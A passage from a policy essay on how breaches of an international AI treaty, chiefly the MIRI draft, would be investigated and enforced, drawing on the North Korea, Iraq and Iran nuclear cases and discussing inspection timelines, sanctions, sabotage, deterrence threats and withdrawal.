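If the engineers can't explain the loss, a government has to decide whether to complain and request records. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An evasive answer would still meet the deadline, and the complaining government would then have to take the matter to the Executive Council.

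The accused state may have honest reasons to withhold records that contain military or commercial secrets. Harack (2026) suggests in *AI Verification* that these records be checked in a neutral data centre like the one in the Oxford report, so that the other side learns only whether the work followed the rules. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way for organisations to inspect shared code and run it on one another's private data.

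Such demonstrations can rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't count on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The verifier may also want to keep its tests secret so that the accused can't prepare for them, which gives the two sides another point to dispute. None of this recovers the lost traffic, because a commitment can only identify missing data.

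The next stage is an inspection, which the draft's Executive Council must approve by consensus. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. The MIRI draft would be much stronger with a similar rule. As written, in an emergency its director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits for up to 30 days, but can't order an inspection.

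After the council approves an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The state must approve the inspection team, so it can still cause delay by objecting to particular inspectors. Each state faces at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the council agrees to more. If a covert project spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites, visiting each site once would use up the year's allowance. A cheating state could also waste inspections by making unrelated buildings look suspicious.

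The council then decides whether there was a breach, again by consensus. This process could work against a smaller state, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. The draft gives both countries everything its technical body learns and lets them run their own investigations, so in a dispute between the two, each would reach its own verdict. The best evidence might come from a person, such as an engineer who knows whether someone ordered the disks destroyed. The draft requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel.

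### North Korea's missing plutonium

In 1992 North Korea let IAEA inspectors in and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces at the site and analysed the dust. Part of the plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The declaration was evidently wrong, but the inspectors couldn't tell whether North Korea had hidden a few grams or enough for a bomb.

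American satellite pictures showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste that might have settled the question. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. The agency's board, made up of 35 governments, gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

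In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how it had run the reactor. The United States considered bombing the site but then negotiated. In October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in exchange for oil and two new reactors. The deal made inspectors wait years for a full accounting, which they never got. It collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

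The inspectors took good measurements and quickly showed that something was wrong, but they couldn't make North Korea open two sites. Governments then chose leniency, which kept the reactor frozen for eight years. A similar bargain would achieve less under an AI agreement if the state had already copied a forbidden model, because switching off the chips would not remove the copies.

### Iraq's missing weapons

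Governments treated Iraq's missing records as proof of cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors compared the chemical and biological weapons Iraq had produced with those they could confirm it had destroyed, and the totals didn't match. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the rest in 1991 without keeping proper records. This was largely true, but Iraq couldn't prove it, and its earlier lies and obstruction made the claim hard to believe.

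In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the evidence for the nuclear programme was a purchase of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. Much of the case on biological weapons depended on one defector, whom American intelligence officers had not questioned directly.

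Inspectors returned on 27 November and visited hundreds of sites without finding any stockpiles. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors wanted several more months, but they left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles.

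An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had discounted evidence against their theory and had in effect required Iraq to prove that it had no weapons. The owner of the failed disks would be in a similar position, since later cooperation could not restore the data. When records are permanently lost, a treaty could require extra monitoring instead of proof, which an honest state can at least accept. Clearer rules of evidence might not have prevented the Iraq war, though, because it began even after inspectors had undermined parts of the case for it.

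### The time available

Suppose that the lost traffic in the invented case went to a hidden site with 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the site could perform:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the project could reach the same capability with 10²⁵ FLOP, in about three days.

| Procedure | Time |
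|---|---|
| MIRI draft, from complaint to inspectors' entry | 6 days if the state uses all the time allowed, plus the council's deliberations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from notice of a challenge inspection to entry | About 5 days |
| North Korea, from request for a special inspection to finding of breach | 51 days, without the inspection |
| Iraq, from inspectors' return in 2002 to their departure | 111 days, without a final answer |
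| Iran, from the IAEA's first visit to the Natanz enrichment site to finding of breach | 31 months |

Nobody has adopted MIRI's treaty procedure, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have apparently never requested a challenge inspection. Governments' actual disputes took much longer than these procedures are meant to take.

MIRI's timetable could leave enough time to interrupt a 29-day training run if someone noticed it early and the council agreed quickly. A three-day run would finish two days before the accused state had to explain itself, and inspectors would then be looking for a model that fits on a few disks.

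The comparison leaves out the years a covert project could need to collect chips, build a site and do experiments before its main training run. The MIRI draft bans hidden chips even when they are switched off, so members could act long before training starts. Members would gain more time by investigating missing chips quickly than by shortening the procedure after a run has begun.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is compatible with the 29-day figure, which covers one run of a fixed size rather than a whole research programme. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's large ones could probably do so in a few months. This is a good reason to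 prefer an agreement to a race. But a covert project might need only one successful run to build a model that helps with biological weapons.

### What members can do about a breach

The mildest response is suspension, where members could require the owner to switch off a suspect data centre during the investigation. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, keeping 100,000 of them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, which members could repay if they found no breach. Suspension would stop any forbidden run at that data centre without anyone having to decide first who was guilty, but it wouldn't stop a run at a hidden site.

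Members could also refuse to sell the state more chips, and the MIRI draft would let the council demand that it give up some of its existing ones. A sales ban would not stop a training run already under way on chips the state owns. Sanctions can take years to work. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, and Iran agreed to major limits on its nuclear programme only in 2015. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

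Sabotage can work faster. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, computer code that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued its programme. Similar code might corrupt a training run or damage a data centre's cooling system. The most extreme response is military force. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the Fordow enrichment plant. Sabotage or force might stop a hidden run that was almost finished, but only if the attacker knew where it was. The damage from either would be hard to undo if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

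The MIRI draft would allow any member to use both. It calls them "protective actions" and says they should be a last resort, normally after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The attacker needs credible evidence, must publish its aims and the conditions for stopping, and may not seek territory or a change of government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards.

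These rules leave a lot of room for mistakes. An attacker doesn't need the council's approval first, and the United States or China could veto a later finding against itself. The draft counts unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government could treat an illegal run that would not have produced anything dangerous as grounds for an attack. It is also hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after its data centre had been blown up.

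Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down the conditions for doing so. They chose short deadlines, hoping governments would wait for a ruling. That seems reasonable for disputes with smaller states, but short deadlines do little for the United States and China while each can block the ruling.

### Relying on threats to disable a rival's project

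Some people would rely mainly on the threat of sabotage, with or without a treaty. Large AI projects depend on power lines, cooling and software that a rival could damage. If each government expected the other to disable any attempt to get far ahead, neither would gain much by trying. The threat also applies to countries that haven't signed a treaty, and it doesn't require rivals to trust one another or agree on whether a breach occurred.

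Knowing when to respond to a suspected breach is difficult. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each side knows the other can detect it. Signs of a dangerous AI project are much less clear. The critic compares them to a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, announcing that missiles might be in the air.

A government that believes the danger is enormous may also attack on weak evidence. In a simple model, attacking seems worthwhile if:

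chance of cheating > cost of attacking ÷ (chance that the attack works × harm prevented)

Suppose a government rates the downside of attacking at 10 and the harm from cheating at 100, and an attack would prevent that harm half the time. It would then attack if it put the chance of cheating above 20%. At the 30% from the invented case, it would attack despite a 70% chance that the other side was innocent. If it put the harm at 1,000, the threshold would fall to 2%. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone could therefore find an attack reasonable on evidence that would convince hardly anyone else.

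The other side would respond by hiding, burying or spreading out its data centres, which would also make inspection harder. It might also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage and retaliate. Threats are probably useful as a last resort against a project that everyone can see, but they are much more dangerous as the usual response to a mismatch in the records.

### How Plan A would handle a breach

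Under Plan A, companies would update their public research logs continuously, so rivals could notice a forbidden experiment almost at once. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo objects to relying on auditors who visit once a month because a company could do a lot between visits. Inspectors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, while a competitor's experts would have the knowledge and the motive to object. Public logs should shorten investigations of declared sites, but a covert project wouldn't publish any.

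Plan A has no formal procedure for disputes, so governments would answer a suspected breach by complaining, bargaining and perhaps imposing tariffs. The last resort would be to destroy the other side's new data centres. Kokotajlo wants destroying them to be expensive so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. The data centres would be in third countries so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a war than missiles landing near Washington.

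Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail. In his example, a new American president lets companies start building superintelligence after some real progress in safety. Other governments are worried but not sure enough to wreck their own economies, so they do nothing. He thinks even this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several years to study the problem. Even if he is right, the threat would have failed to enforce the deal when the evidence was mixed, as it probably would be in most real disputes.

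### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months, it must either move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places abroad that the council approves or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it remains open to attack if credible evidence suggests that it is trying to build superintelligence.

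These terms depend on a state obeying an agreement it no longer wants. A state that kept control of 100,000 H100s and expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice could complete twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before its withdrawal took effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea. They suggest that members could add safeguards like the kill switches and foreign data centres that Plan A relies on, but their basic draft includes none of these.

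A state may also leave when nobody has cheated. In 2018, the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. That deal's collapse shows why members would want protection against withdrawal even if inspections worked perfectly.
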